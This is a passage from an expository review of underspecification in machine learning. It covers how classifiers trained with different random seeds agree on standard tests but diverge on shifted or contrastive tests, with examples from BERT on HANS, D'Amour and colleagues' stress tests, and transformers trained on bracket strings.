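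*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) examines how precisely a test can measure κ. In the example above, a test set of 1,000 items gives a standard error of about 0.06, so a measured value of 0.47 is compatible with true values from roughly 0.35 to 0.60. The measure also counts two wrong answers as a match even if one classifier calls a cat a dog and the other calls it a truck. The paper cites a variant that compares the labels instead.

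*More Accurate, Less Human* (2026), which compared 45 vision models with ten people, shows that error consistency (κ) is a rescaled covariance between a model's correct answers and people's accuracy on each item. Accuracy doesn't determine this covariance, but it limits κ. If one classifier is 99% accurate and the other 90%, they must differ on at least 9% of items, and κ can't exceed 0.17 even if the less accurate one also misses every item the better one misses. *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (2026) notes that a model's κ with people must therefore approach zero as its accuracy approaches 100%.

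This complicates comparisons between people and machines. *LAION-C* (2025), a benchmark of distorted images, reports values between 0.15 and 0.45 for models and people and concludes that they still behave quite differently. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) attributes part of the low consistency in earlier comparisons to differences in accuracy. It also reports a κ of only about 0.23 between different deep networks, so low values aren't unique to comparisons between people and machines.

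### How often independently trained classifiers agree

Nakkiran and Bansal (2020), in *Distributional Generalization*, trained pairs of identical learners on separate parts of the same dataset. The two classifiers in a pair agreed on test items about as often as each was correct. This held for residual networks, kernel methods and decision trees that fitted their training data perfectly, even when their test accuracy was low.

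Two classifiers that are each right half the time on a ten-class problem would agree on 28% of items if their errors were independent and spread evenly over the wrong classes, and on all items if they made exactly the same mistakes. The observed pattern implies agreement near 50%. With two classes and 95% accuracy, the same pattern implies 95% agreement and a κ of 0.47, as in the worked example.

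Agreement between classifiers can therefore estimate average accuracy without test labels. But Nakkiran and Bansal found that agreement doesn't predict accuracy on individual inputs, and that the relationship weakens on OOD inputs.

In *Task Discovery*, Atanov, Filatov and colleagues (2022) kept the network architecture fixed and searched for ways of dividing CIFAR-10 images into two classes on which networks trained from different initial weights would agree. Agreement on new images was close to 50% when the training labels were random, but much higher when they followed the dataset's real categories. The search also found other divisions with high agreement, including one that seemed to depend on the image background. High agreement shows that training favours a particular rule, which need not be the one a person had in mind. Atanov and colleagues used such rules to split a dataset into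 training and test images so that networks failed on the test images, without changing any pixels or labels.

### Placing whole learners on a map

Bekerman, Chen and colleagues, in *Vectorization of Bias in Machine Learning Algorithms*, summarize many training runs of one learner in an "inductive orientation vector". They set aside five test items with two possible labels each, giving 2⁵ = 32 possible labellings, and trained the learner 20 times on each of 800 random subsets of the remaining data. The vector lists the average probability of each labelling.

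The distance between two learners is the sum of the squared differences between their vectors. Bekerman and colleagues divided each distance by the largest one for the same dataset and averaged the results over ten datasets. These are some distances from a nearest-neighbour learner that takes a vote among 11 neighbours:

| Learner | Distance |
|---|---|
| Random forest, 25 trees | 0.064 |
| Gradient boosting (also built from trees) | 0.085 |
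| Single decision tree | 0.144 |
| Logistic regression | 0.202 |
| Nearest neighbour, one neighbour | 0.287 |
| Naive Bayes | 0.454 |

Nearest neighbours, forests and trees are close together, which fits earlier theory that describes forests as a kind of weighted neighbourhood method. Naive Bayes, which assumes that features are independent within each class, is far from everything else. In the table, the 11-neighbour version of nearest neighbours is closer to logistic regression than to the one-neighbour version, although Bekerman and colleagues suggest that changing a learner's settings often doesn't fundamentally change the learner.

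This large distance also shows a weakness of the measure. A learner with one neighbour is sensitive to small changes in the training data, so its probability is spread over many labellings. Two learners can therefore be far apart because one is less stable, even if they favour the same boundary on average. The five items also come from the same distribution as the training data, so two learners could be close on this measure and still extrapolate differently.

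### Digits that lie between two classes

Mixing pixels produces images that nobody would need to classify. In *Examining Neural Network Behavior at the Classification Boundary*, Vlaar (2021) instead used a generative adversarial network, which learns to produce images resembling its training images. The network created digits that change gradually from one class into another. A shape halfway between a 4 and a 9, for example, could be someone's careless handwriting.

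Vlaar had volunteers and several neural networks classify the images. Networks with the same accuracy on the standard MNIST test set behaved differently on these images. More accurate networks misclassified fewer of them, and their predictions on the images that people found hard varied less between training runs.

Less variation between runs isn't necessarily better. If half the volunteers read a digit as a 4 and half as a 9, a network that calls it a 4 in every run is reproducible but gives no sign that the image is ambiguous. Vlaar asks how a network should behave on such an image. Measuring test accuracy can't settle this, because it requires a single correct label.

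### The other 3,070 dimensions

A map of a plane covers only two of the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) examined up to 50 at once. For each of 100 test images, they searched for the smallest change that would alter the network's label, then the smallest such change perpendicular to the first, and so on. In an ordinarily trained network, even the fiftieth change was too small to notice. On Somepalli and colleagues' maps, a photograph can lie well inside a large region of its own class even though an invisible change in a direction outside the plane would give it a different label.

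Paiton and colleagues also tested random combinations of these directions and found that the distance to the boundary grew slowly and smoothly as they added dimensions. They conclude that the boundary is close throughout a large subspace, not only in a few isolated directions. But they had to leave out boundary points with impossible pixel values, and for the ordinary network the remaining points covered as little as 40% of the sampled directions. The evidence for a nearby boundary is therefore weaker between the 50 directions than along them.

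The training method affected the boundary's distance and curvature much more than architecture or test accuracy did. Adversarial training moved the boundary farther from the images and made it flatter. These results are compatible with the differences between architectures that Somepalli and colleagues found, because that study compared the labels networks give between images, not the boundary's distance from each image. Paiton and colleagues' main comparison also covers only two residual networks, a much narrower range of architectures than Somepalli and colleagues studied.

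Averaging over 500 planes reduces the chance of drawing conclusions from an unusual one, but every plane consists of mixtures of three training images. If a new hospital stains its tissue samples differently, the staining may shift its images in a direction that none of these planes contains. Two networks with almost identical maps could then give different diagnoses for the same image.

*Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) cites an argument by Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues that networks with similar behaviour on one slice of the input space may behave differently elsewhere. This limits any comparison of outputs. These researchers instead compare networks by their weights alone, but their method works only for a special class of architectures, and they doubt that a practical equivalent exists for the networks now in common use. For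 now, experimenters still have to choose test inputs. Those comparing text classifiers that differ only in their random seed can't average three sentences to make a map, so they have to write the sentences in between.

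## One hundred BERT classifiers that differ only in random seed

For text, the inputs in between have to be sentences that two likely rules label differently. In natural language inference, a classifier reads a premise and a hypothesis. It should answer "entailment" if the premise implies the hypothesis, "contradiction" if the premise rules it out, and "neutral" otherwise.

In ordinary collections of such pairs, a hypothesis that reuses the premise's words usually follows from it. A classifier can therefore do well by comparing words and ignoring how the sentence arranges them. HANS, a test set from 2019, targets three shortcuts of this kind:

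| Shortcut | What it assumes a premise implies | Premise | Hypothesis it wrongly accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | any sentence made from its words | The doctor was paid by the actor. | The doctor paid the actor. |
| Subsequence | any unbroken run of its words | The doctor near the actor danced. | The actor danced. |
| Constituent | any complete grammatical unit in it | If the artist slept, the actor ran. | The artist slept. |

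For each shortcut, HANS has five types of pair where the shortcut leads to the right answer and five where it leads to the wrong one. "Contradiction" and "neutral" both count as "non-entailment". A classifier that follows the shortcuts labels every pair "entailment", so it scores 100% on the pairs where the shortcuts work and 0% on the pairs where they fail.

### Nearly equal on one test, far apart on another

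In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned Google's 2018 language model BERT 100 times on MNLI, a large collection of inference pairs. The runs all started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the order of the training examples and the starting weights of the small classification layer on top of BERT.

On 9,815 held-out MNLI sentence pairs, all 100 classifiers scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. On average, two classifiers gave the same label to 93.1% of the examples. All 100 were right on 6,526 examples and wrong on 526, some of which arguably have incorrect labels in the dataset.

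The classifiers differed most on HANS pairs where the hypothesis reuses the premise's words but doesn't follow from it:

| Type of pair | Premise | Hypothesis | Lowest | Mean | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and object swapped | The doctor visited the lawyer. | The lawyer visited the doctor. | 0% | 19% | 66% |
| Prepositional phrase | The tourist by the manager saw the artists. | The artists saw the manager. | 4% | 41% | 76% |
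| Relative clause | The actors saw the author who the judge advised. | The author saw the judge. | 9% | 33% | 67% |
| Conjunction | The doctors saw the athlete and the judge. | The athlete saw the judge. | 12% | 45% | 72% |
| Passive | The student was stopped by the doctor. | The student stopped the doctor. | 0% | 1% | 4% |

Over all five types, the scores ran from 5% to 55%. The best classifier used sentence structure to some extent, although its score was close to the 50% expected from a coin flip. Every classifier accepted at least 93% of the overlapping hypotheses that follow from their premises, but the best one accepted only 45% of those that don't. The worst accepted 95% of the hypotheses that don't follow, so it hardly used sentence structure at all.

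Accuracy was lower and varied less for the other two shortcuts, ranging from 1% to 14% for subsequences and from 3% to 24% for constituents. Within these groups, accuracy on some types of pairs still varied a lot. For pairs like "Unless the senators ran, the professors recommended the doctor" and "The senators ran", it ranged from 14% to 70%.

The seed made almost no difference on passives. Nearly every classifier wrongly accepted "The student stopped the doctor", and they also accepted 99% to 100% of the passive pairs where the hypothesis does follow. Repeating the training run thus shows that the pipeline determined the labels of passive pairs, whereas the labels of swapped pairs depended on the seed.

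Earlier experiments had found similar variation on artificial tasks whose training sets deliberately left out certain examples, but MNLI is ordinary text, not designed to be ambiguous. McCoy and colleagues suggest that training can end at many different solutions, none of which the network favors, so small chance differences decide which one it reaches. They propose using models with stronger inductive biases, or training data that represent more kinds of sentence.

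### Two groups of classifiers in separate basins

Later work found that the classifiers that use word overlap and those that use some syntax also differ in their weights. Suppose every setting of a network's weights is a place on a map, and the height of the ground is the network's loss, which measures how badly it fits the data. Training moves downhill into a basin. To check whether two trained networks share a basin, a researcher mixes their weights,

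(1 − t) × (weights of A) + t × (weights of B)

and measures the loss as t goes from 0 to 1. If the loss stays low throughout, the networks are linearly connected. If it rises on the way, a barrier lies between them.

Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, found large loss barriers between some pairs of text classifiers fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights, though researchers had widely assumed such networks would be connected. They tested three tasks: MNLI, recognizing paraphrased questions, and judging whether a sentence is grammatical. On each, the classifiers formed clusters, with low loss between members of a cluster and barriers between clusters. One MNLI cluster behaved under distribution shift as if word order didn't matter, while another used heuristics based on syntax.

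Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity*, describe this division as essentially the same as dividing McCoy and colleagues' 100 classifiers by their scores on the overlap pairs. They built hybrids from the ten best and ten worst of those classifiers, joining the early layers of one to the late layers of another without further training. Hybrids of classifiers from the same group lost almost no accuracy on MNLI, while hybrids of classifiers from different groups lost a significant amount, but only when the first classifier supplied more than about three quarters of the layers. The two groups therefore seem to compute similar features at first and diverge near the end.

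The hybrids revealed a difference between the groups using only MNLI pairs, even though the groups themselves give those pairs very similar labels. But MNLI pairs alone couldn't show which rule each group had learned, and Brown and colleagues had used HANS to choose the groups. Their comparison also leaves out the 80 classifiers in the middle. Finally, a barrier shows that two solutions are separate, but it doesn't explain why a given seed leads to one of them.

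### Stress tests in vision, medicine and text

D'Amour and colleagues looked for the same effect in pipelines like those that companies and hospitals use. They retrained each pipeline several times, changing only the random seed or a similarly arbitrary choice, and confirmed that in-distribution performance stayed nearly constant. They then ran stress tests and asked how much the runs differed, whether in-distribution performance predicted the differences, and whether the differences were too systematic to be due to chance.

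Their stress tests came in three kinds. A stratified test compares performance across subgroups of an ordinary test set, such as patients with different skin types. A shifted test uses inputs from a changed distribution. A contrastive test uses the matched inputs described earlier, which differ in one controlled respect.

For vision, they trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 and fine-tuned 30 copies of BiT, a larger residual network with much more pretraining. For the shifted tests, they used corrupted ImageNet photographs and, separately, ObjectNet, a set of photographs of everyday objects in unusual positions and settings. The table gives mean accuracy, with the standard deviation between runs in brackets.

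| Test | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Low contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

ResNet-50's accuracy varied between seeds more than 20 times as much on pixelated images as on ordinary photographs. The variation depended heavily on the type of shift, and more pretraining did not remove it.

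One of the medical pipelines reads hospital records and predicts whether a patient will develop acute kidney injury within 48 hours. Fifteen versions, from five seeds and three types of recurrent unit, scored between 34.6 and 36.6 on a normalized precision-recall measure. D'Amour and colleagues then shifted the time of day in the records and removed blood tests not directly relevant to diagnosing kidney injury. The timing and choice of tests partly reflect hospital routine, since staff order extra tests at odd hours for patients they are worried about. Performance fell and varied more between versions. Two networks that differed only in seed reacted very differently, and their decisions mostly changed for different patients or at different times.

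In a second medical test, ten copies of a classifier for diabetic eye disease classified images from a type of camera absent from their training data. Their AUCs varied more on these images than on the standard test set. Some extra variation was likely because there were only 287 images from the new camera, compared with 3,712 in the standard set, but the difference was still statistically significant in a test that accounted for sample size (p = 0.007).

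D'Amour and colleagues pretrained BERT five times from scratch and fine-tuned each copy 20 times. One task was to score how similar two sentences are. All 100 classifiers did this about equally well, and their scores had a correlation of 0.87 to 0.90 with human ratings. The contrastive test checked whether "a doctor is walking" scored as more similar to "a man is walking" or to "a woman is walking", and repeated this for many professions. The correlation between the classifiers' preferences and the actual share of women in each profession ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, depending on the seed.

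McCoy and colleagues could not test whether the pretraining seed matters, because all of their classifiers shared one pretrained BERT. Comparing those five pretrained copies showed that it also makes a systematic difference on HANS and on most of the other inference stress tests. A classifier's performance on one stress test only weakly predicted its performance on another, so passing HANS is little evidence that a classifier handles negation or numbers.

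### When a shortcut really improves accuracy

D'Amour and colleagues' simplest example is an epidemic model rather than a neural network. Early in an epidemic, nearly everyone is still susceptible, and the number of infections grows at a daily rate of about β − 1/D, where β is the transmission rate and D is the number of days a person stays infectious. This rate is 0.2 both when β is 0.4 and D is 5 and when β is 0.3 and D is 10, so you can't tell the two pairs apart from early case counts. Yet in the standard model, infections peak at about 15% of the population with the first pair and 30% with the second.

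As in the spam example, the correct values of β and D and many incorrect ones all fit the early data perfectly. By contrast, ignoring the surgical ink in the skin-lesion photographs could lower in-distribution accuracy, and retraining with a new seed wouldn't help.

Removing the suspected shortcut and retraining can tell these cases apart. When D'Amour and colleagues removed the time stamps from the kidney data, in-distribution performance stayed the same, so the original networks hadn't needed the time of day, even though they had used it.

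If the word-overlap shortcut improved accuracy on MNLI, classifiers that relied on it less should score lower there. Across D'Amour and colleagues' 100 BERT classifiers, the rank correlation between MNLI accuracy and HANS accuracy was only 0.07, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.14 to 0.27. This doesn't prove that a classifier could drop the shortcut entirely without losing MNLI accuracy, since none of the 100 dropped it entirely.

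If runs with equal in-distribution performance behave differently, that performance didn't determine the behaviour. Agreement between runs doesn't show the opposite, because it can come either from a shortcut that improves performance or from a strong bias in the learner. Such a bias led all of Shah and colleagues' networks to rely on the linear feature, although another feature predicted the label just as well. The uniform failure on passive sentences could come from a useful shortcut or a strong bias. D'Amour and colleagues say that changing only the seed underestimates underspecification, because a pipeline involves many other arbitrary choices.

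### How much of the variation is noise?

A test set is a finite sample, so two equally good classifiers will usually get different scores on it. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, asked how much of the variation between seeds comes from this sampling effect. He trained a small residual network 60,000 times on CIFAR-10. Average accuracy was 94.42%, and the best and worst runs were 1.4 percentage points apart.

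Jordan then split the test set into two halves. The quarter of runs with the highest accuracy on one half were only 0.02 points more accurate than average on the other. Those runs had done well on particular images by chance, and their advantage didn't carry over to new ones.

To estimate the real differences, he first worked out how much variation luck alone would produce. If a share εᵢ of runs misclassifies image i, and errors on different images are independent, the variance of test accuracy is the sum of εᵢ(1 − εᵢ) divided by n², where n is the number of test images. His estimate of the true variance is what remains after subtracting this:

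true variance = n/(n − 1) × [observed variance − (1/n²) Σ εᵢ(1 − εᵢ)]

On CIFAR-10, the standard deviation of test accuracy across runs was 0.149 points, and independent errors alone would give 0.145. The remaining standard deviation is √(0.149² − 0.145²), or about 0.03 points, so the runs had nearly the same accuracy on the underlying distribution. Differences in test accuracy between seeds are therefore mostly noise, and so is the apparent advantage of the best seed.

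The same method gave much larger values for some other cases:

| Training and test | Estimated true standard deviation between seeds |
|---|---|
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 0.034 points |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet-V2 (new photographs, similar source) | 0.071 |
| ResNet-18, ObjectNet | 0.179 |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet-R (art and other renditions) | 0.181 |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet-Sketch | 0.257 |
| BERT-base, recognizing paraphrases | 0.21 |
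| BERT-large, recognizing paraphrases | 2.08 |

Real differences between seeds are therefore larger on shifted test sets, as D'Amour and colleagues claimed. In distribution, seeds hardly matter except for BERT-large, because its fine-tuning is unstable. Jordan has no explanation for why the variance rises with distribution shift.

His reasoning also applies to McCoy and colleagues' results. Two of their classifiers gave different labels to 6.9% of the MNLI pairs, so independent errors could produce a standard deviation of at most about 0.19 points. Over 100 runs, that would give a range of up to roughly 0.9 points. The actual range was 1.2 points, so much of the spread on MNLI may be noise. But on pairs that swap the subject and object, the standard deviation was 17 points. Independent errors could produce a standard deviation that large only on a test with about five pairs, and HANS has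 far more. The errors there were not independent, because a classifier that ignores word order gets nearly all such pairs wrong.

The differences between seeds don't seem to come from any particular random choice. Jordan fixed every random choice and multiplied one weight by 1.001 at the start of training. After long training, the altered network disagreed with the original on 5.14% of test images, compared with 5.19% for networks with entirely different seeds.

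### Accuracy on a line

Other evidence suggests that in-distribution tests are more informative than these results imply. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) plotted many models' accuracy on shifted tests against their in-distribution accuracy, using a scale that stretches out values near 0% and 100%. The shifted tests included satellite images, wildlife photographs, and new versions of the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test sets. On many of these shifts, the points lay close to a straight line regardless of architecture, training set size or length of training. The relationship was weaker for some artificial corruptions and for Camelyon17, the collection of tissue images from several hospitals.

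Both findings appear in D'Amour and colleagues' vision results. Going from ResNet-50 to BiT raised accuracy from 75.9% to 86.2% on ImageNet and from 25.9% to 52.0% on ObjectNet. But among the 50 copies of ResNet-50, ImageNet accuracy had a rank correlation of only 0.22 with ObjectNet accuracy, and the confidence interval included zero. A line can fit models of very different quality well and still be of little use for choosing among equally accurate ones.

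HANS shows how far a model can be from such a line. If the BERT classifiers followed a line of slope one on the stretched scale, their 1.2-point range on MNLI would correspond to about two points on the overlap pairs, but the actual range was 50 points. The pairs were chosen so that word overlap fails on them, whereas a new collection of photographs probably contains many images on which the old shortcuts still work.

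In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Lin and colleagues (2022) object to the general conclusion. They report real datasets on which better in-distribution accuracy went with worse OOD accuracy. They also argue that earlier studies could miss this pattern because of their model selection. If researchers all train in similar ways and keep the models with the best in-distribution scores, they leave out models that give up some of that accuracy for better OOD accuracy.

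Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022) found in *Agreement-on-the-Line* that when OOD accuracy is linearly related to in-distribution accuracy, the agreement between pairs of neural networks follows nearly the same line. One can therefore estimate the line from unlabelled OOD inputs and use it to predict OOD accuracy.

Nakkiran and Bansal found the simpler pattern that two classifiers agree about as often as each is correct. Jordan credits the explanation to earlier work by Jiang and colleagues. Suppose that among images that 30% of training runs label "cat", 30% are cats, and that the same holds for every other percentage and class. With two classes, consider the images that a fraction q of runs label positive. On average, a randomly chosen run is wrong on a fraction 2q(1 − q) of them, and two randomly chosen runs disagree on the same fraction. Average error therefore equals average disagreement.

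Agreement is misleading when this kind of calibration fails. McCoy and colleagues' classifiers agreed on 93.1% of MNLI pairs but were only about 84% accurate. The ResNet-50 copies disagreed on 16.0% of ImageNet test images, while each got 24.1% wrong. In both cases the classifiers shared many errors, so estimating their accuracy from their agreement would give too high a figure.

### Equal OOD accuracy with different boundaries

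Even a perfect prediction of OOD accuracy would not determine a classifier's decision boundary, because classifiers with different boundaries can have the same accuracy, as they can in-distribution. In the spam example, suppose a message is junk only if it has both a link and an unknown sender. An OOD test contains equal numbers of the two unseen kinds of message, those with only a link and those with only an unknown sender. The "link alone" filter gets the first kind wrong and the second right, and the "sender alone" filter does the reverse, so both score 50% while disagreeing on every message.

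The ObjectNet results come close to this on real photographs. The copies of ResNet-50 scored about 25.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.2 points, but two copies gave different labels to 50.9% of the images on average. They agreed on the other 49.1%, but both could be right on at most about 25.9%, so they gave the same wrong label to at least 23% of the images.

The choice of OOD test also matters. Across Jordan's 1,000 ImageNet networks, accuracy on sketches explained about 0.1% of the variation in accuracy on ObjectNet. D'Amour and colleagues analysed a simplified model, a wide network with random first-layer weights, and found that a small shift in the inputs could triple one network's error and barely affect another with the same in-distribution error. The direction of the harmful shift depended on the random weights, so two such networks could do equally well on many shifts and still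 differ on another.

### Medical comparisons and certified robustness

If results vary with the random seed, a researcher who trains each of two methods only once may mistake a difference between seeds for a difference between methods. Sanchez, Macias Gordaliza and Bach Cuadra (2025), in *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority*, estimated how much this weakens claims in medical imaging. They added each method's variance between seeds to an existing formula for the probability that the apparently better method is really the worse one. They used a standard deviation between seeds of 1 point, within the range of 0.2 to 2.4 points reported in published studies.

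With that value, a researcher needs a difference of more than about 3 points to be confident that one method is better. Even with unlimited test data, the seeds alone give the difference between two single runs a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.4, points. An observed lead of 1 point would then be in the wrong direction about 24% of the time. Training each method with several seeds and comparing the averages would reduce this uncertainty.

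These figures are probably too pessimistic for large test sets, as Sanchez and colleagues acknowledge. The studies behind the 1-point estimate had between 16 and 188 test cases. By Jordan's formula for two classes, equally good classifiers with 90% accuracy would still vary by about 2.2 points on 100 cases. The formula doesn't apply exactly, because the studies measured AUC and the overlap of outlined regions instead of accuracy, but the simulation may count some of the same noise twice.

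Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, measured certified robustness, which reflects the decision boundary more directly. A network is certifiably robust at an input if a program can prove that changing any of the pixels by up to a given amount won't alter the label. Le and Cao trained ten small residual networks on MNIST digits and ten to detect frost in images of the surface of Mars, then tried to certify 100 inputs for each network.

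| Dataset | Standard deviation of accuracy | Largest standard deviation of certified share |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.057 points | 28.9 points |
| Mars frost | 0.198 points | 11.8 points |

On MNIST, the program certified an average of 54.3% of inputs at the perturbation size with the most variation. The largest improvement that Le and Cao found in 11 papers on certified robustness was 9.85 points, and none of the papers reported a confidence interval.

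The MNIST result is hard to attribute to luck with particular inputs. With 100 inputs, independent luck on each one could produce a standard deviation of at most 5 points. When Le and Cao split the inputs into halves, networks with a high certified share on one half also tended to have a high share on the other, with a correlation of at least 0.966. For the Mars images, the correlation was as low as 0.311, and the standard deviation for most perturbation sizes was between 4.9 and 6.3 points, little more than luck could explain.

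Le and Cao stopped each training run when its test accuracy reached a fixed threshold, which by itself makes the accuracies nearly equal. The program had five minutes to certify each input, and an input it couldn't certify in that time may still be robust. Some of the variation may therefore reflect how easy each network is to verify, as well as how far its boundary lies from the digits.

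## Counting brackets or checking their nesting

The BERT classifiers that differed so widely on HANS had trained on ordinary English, which fits more rules than anyone could list. Strings of brackets allow a cleaner experiment. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Wattenberg and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers on bracket strings that fit two known rules. They then used each network's internals to try to predict which rule it would follow on strings where the two rules give different answers.

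### Where the two rules part

Each network reads a string of round brackets and labels it true or false. Under the counting rule, a string is true if it has as many closing brackets as opening ones. The nesting rule also requires every closing bracket to match an earlier opening one. We can check both rules by reading from left to right, adding 1 for each opening bracket and subtracting 1 for each closing one. The counting rule requires the running total to end at zero, and the nesting rule also requires that it never drop below zero.

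| String | Running total | Counting | Nesting | In training? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `(())` | 1, 2, 1, 0 | true | true | yes |
| `()()` | 1, 0, 1, 0 | true | true | yes |
| `(()(` | 1, 2, 1, 2 | false | false | yes |
| `))()` | −1, −2, −1, −2 | false | false | yes |
| `())(` | 1, 0, −1, 0 | true | false | no |
| `)()(` | −1, 0, −1, 0 | true | false | no |

Half the training strings satisfy both rules and half satisfy neither, so either rule labels them all correctly. The OOD test consists of 1,000 strings like those in the last two rows, with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but incorrect nesting.

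Li and colleagues report OOD accuracy according to the nesting rule, so a network scores 100% if it labels every test string false and 0% if it labels every one true. A score of 0% therefore means that the network consistently followed the counting rule, which fits the training data as well as the nesting rule does.

### Three clusters of networks

The networks had one, two or three layers, with two or four attention heads in each. An attention head determines how much each position in the string draws on each earlier one. Li and colleagues also used three strengths of weight decay (0, 0.001 and 0.01), which shrinks the weights throughout training, much like an L2 penalty. For each of the 18 settings, they trained 15 networks, combining five sets of initial weights with three orders of the training data.

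All 270 networks reached at least 99% accuracy in distribution. On the out-of-distribution test, 66 scored exactly 0% and 28 scored 90% or more. Li and colleagues plotted the networks so that those with similar outputs on the test strings lay close together, and three clusters appeared. One contained networks that count brackets, and another contained networks that mostly follow the nesting rule. The 18 networks in the third scored about 55% and gave nearly identical answers.

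Only three networks labelled every test string as the nesting rule requires. Another 158 fall outside the groups just counted, some close to one rule and others well between the two. The scores are therefore less clear-cut than Li and colleagues suggest when they take the clusters as support for the view that a network either follows a rule or doesn't, with little in between.

### A rule that looks only at the first bracket

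The networks in the third cluster label a test string true if it begins with an opening bracket and false otherwise. This explains their score, because among strings of 20 brackets with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but faulty nesting, exactly 55% begin with a closing bracket. They can't be using this rule alone on ordinary data, where it would be right only about 75% of the time.

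Li and colleagues suggest that the 18 networks early in training learn a circuit that checks the first bracket, then learn a better method that overrides this circuit on familiar strings but not on unfamiliar ones. All 18 were among the 30 networks with one layer and no weight decay. Every one-layer network trained with weight decay ended up counting, which fits this explanation if weight decay removes circuits that are no longer needed. Many one-layer networks that ended up counting also went through a stage with the same 55% OOD accuracy.

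The evidence also fits a simpler rule, which labels a string true if it has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets and begins with an opening bracket. This rule labels every training string correctly, because a properly nested string always begins with an opening bracket and every false training string has unequal numbers. The test strings all have equal numbers, so their labels under this rule depend only on the first bracket. The rule therefore checks nesting only partially, because it tests whether the running total of opening minus closing brackets is negative at the first position and nowhere else.

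The third cluster may therefore just be another function that fits the training data, like AND in the spam example, applied in the same way to every string. Weight decay should remove the first-bracket check under this account too, since a network that counts brackets can fit the training data without it. To decide between the two accounts, researchers would have to find the part of the network that performs the check and see whether it acts on ordinary strings.

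### No single simplest rule

Depth strongly affected which rule a network learned. Of the 66 networks with a score of 0%, 61 had one layer, five had three layers and none had two. One-layer networks never learned nesting. Two-layer networks tended towards it, and only 2% of them scored below 20%. Three-layer networks varied most, but the largest group of them counted brackets. The number of attention heads made no significant difference.

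Weight decay made networks with one or three layers more likely to count brackets, and two-layer networks more likely to check their nesting. At the strongest setting, every two-layer network scored above 50%.

If one rule were simplest for every network, a penalty on large weights should favour it at every depth. Li and colleagues conclude that the simplest rule depends on the architecture, consistent with earlier evidence against a universal simplicity bias. However, training time could explain part of the pattern, because networks usually took longer to settle on nesting than on counting, and only 53% had settled near either rule by the end of training. A three-layer network that was still changing might have reached a different rule with more training.

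With everything else fixed, changing either the random initial weights or the random order of the training data could also move OOD accuracy by more than 90 percentage points. Both had about the same influence.

### Predicting the rule from attention

Each network produces its label at a marker after the last bracket, so Li and colleagues examined how each head distributes attention from that marker over the string. They call a position a violation if the running total there is negative. In some heads, attention separated violations from all other positions in at least 80% of the strings that contained both. Many training strings labeled false contain violations, so they could find these heads without using any OOD strings.

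Two main types of attention head emerged. A violation-detecting head always attends more to violations than to other positions. A sign-matching head does this only if the string ends on a violation, and otherwise attends more to the other positions. Neither type appeared in a network's first layer, which may be why one-layer networks never learned nesting.

Among the 180 networks with two or three layers, 96% of those with such a head followed the nesting rule on most test strings. But only 68% of the networks that followed the nesting rule had one. Li and colleagues also compared three ways of predicting which rule a network followed, using networks held out from the analysis. The table gives each method's AUC for distinguishing networks that followed the nesting rule from the rest.

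| Information used | Random networks held out | All networks with one depth and weight decay held out |
|---|---|---|
| Presence of a violation-tracking head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Five simple statistics of attention | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Depth, number of heads and weight decay | 0.95 | 0.54 |

For a network trained with familiar settings, the settings alone are the best guide. The random samples also include one-layer networks, which have no such heads and never learn nesting, so some of the 0.85 comes from recognizing shallow networks. In the right-hand column, which is the harder test, the settings are almost useless, but the attention patterns still carry some information.

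An attention pattern can predict which rule a network follows without helping the network apply it. Li and colleagues tested this by forcing every head to spread its attention evenly over all earlier positions. Networks with violation-detecting heads on the OOD strings then followed the nesting rule less often. But networks with sign-matching heads followed it more often, so those heads had been hindering the rule that their presence predicts. The results were the same when the researchers altered one head at a time or replaced attention with its average pattern.

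Weight decay makes sign-matching heads more common, so Li and colleagues don't think these heads are leftovers. They suggest that the heads are either a side effect of learning to check nesting or a mechanism that malfunctions on unfamiliar strings. A quarter of the heads that were sign-matching on ordinary strings acted as violation detectors on the OOD strings.

Evening out the attention lowered in-distribution accuracy by only 0.6% on average, and its effects in and out of distribution had a correlation of 0.24. Disabling parts of the network and testing it only on in-distribution strings would therefore have revealed little about which parts matter out of distribution.

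### Which auxiliary moves to the front

English yes-or-no questions offer a similar choice between a rule based on sentence structure and one based on word order. To turn "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait" into a question, a speaker moves "does" to the front. This "does" is both the first auxiliary verb and the main clause's auxiliary. In "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", these are different words. The linear rule, which moves the first auxiliary, gives "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" The hierarchical rule, which moves the main clause's auxiliary, gives "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?"

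The networks in these experiments output whole sentences, but researchers usually score only the first word of the question. This is classification with two labels, so the method applies directly to classifiers.

McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2020), in *Does syntax need to grow on trees?*, trained recurrent networks on questions that fit both a hierarchical rule and a linear one. In a second task, the networks changed past-tense sentences into the present, where the verb could agree with either its subject or the nearest noun. The table shows the median, over 100 runs, of how often networks followed the hierarchical rule on test sentences. Location-based attention selects positions in the input regardless of the words there, while content-based attention depends on the words.

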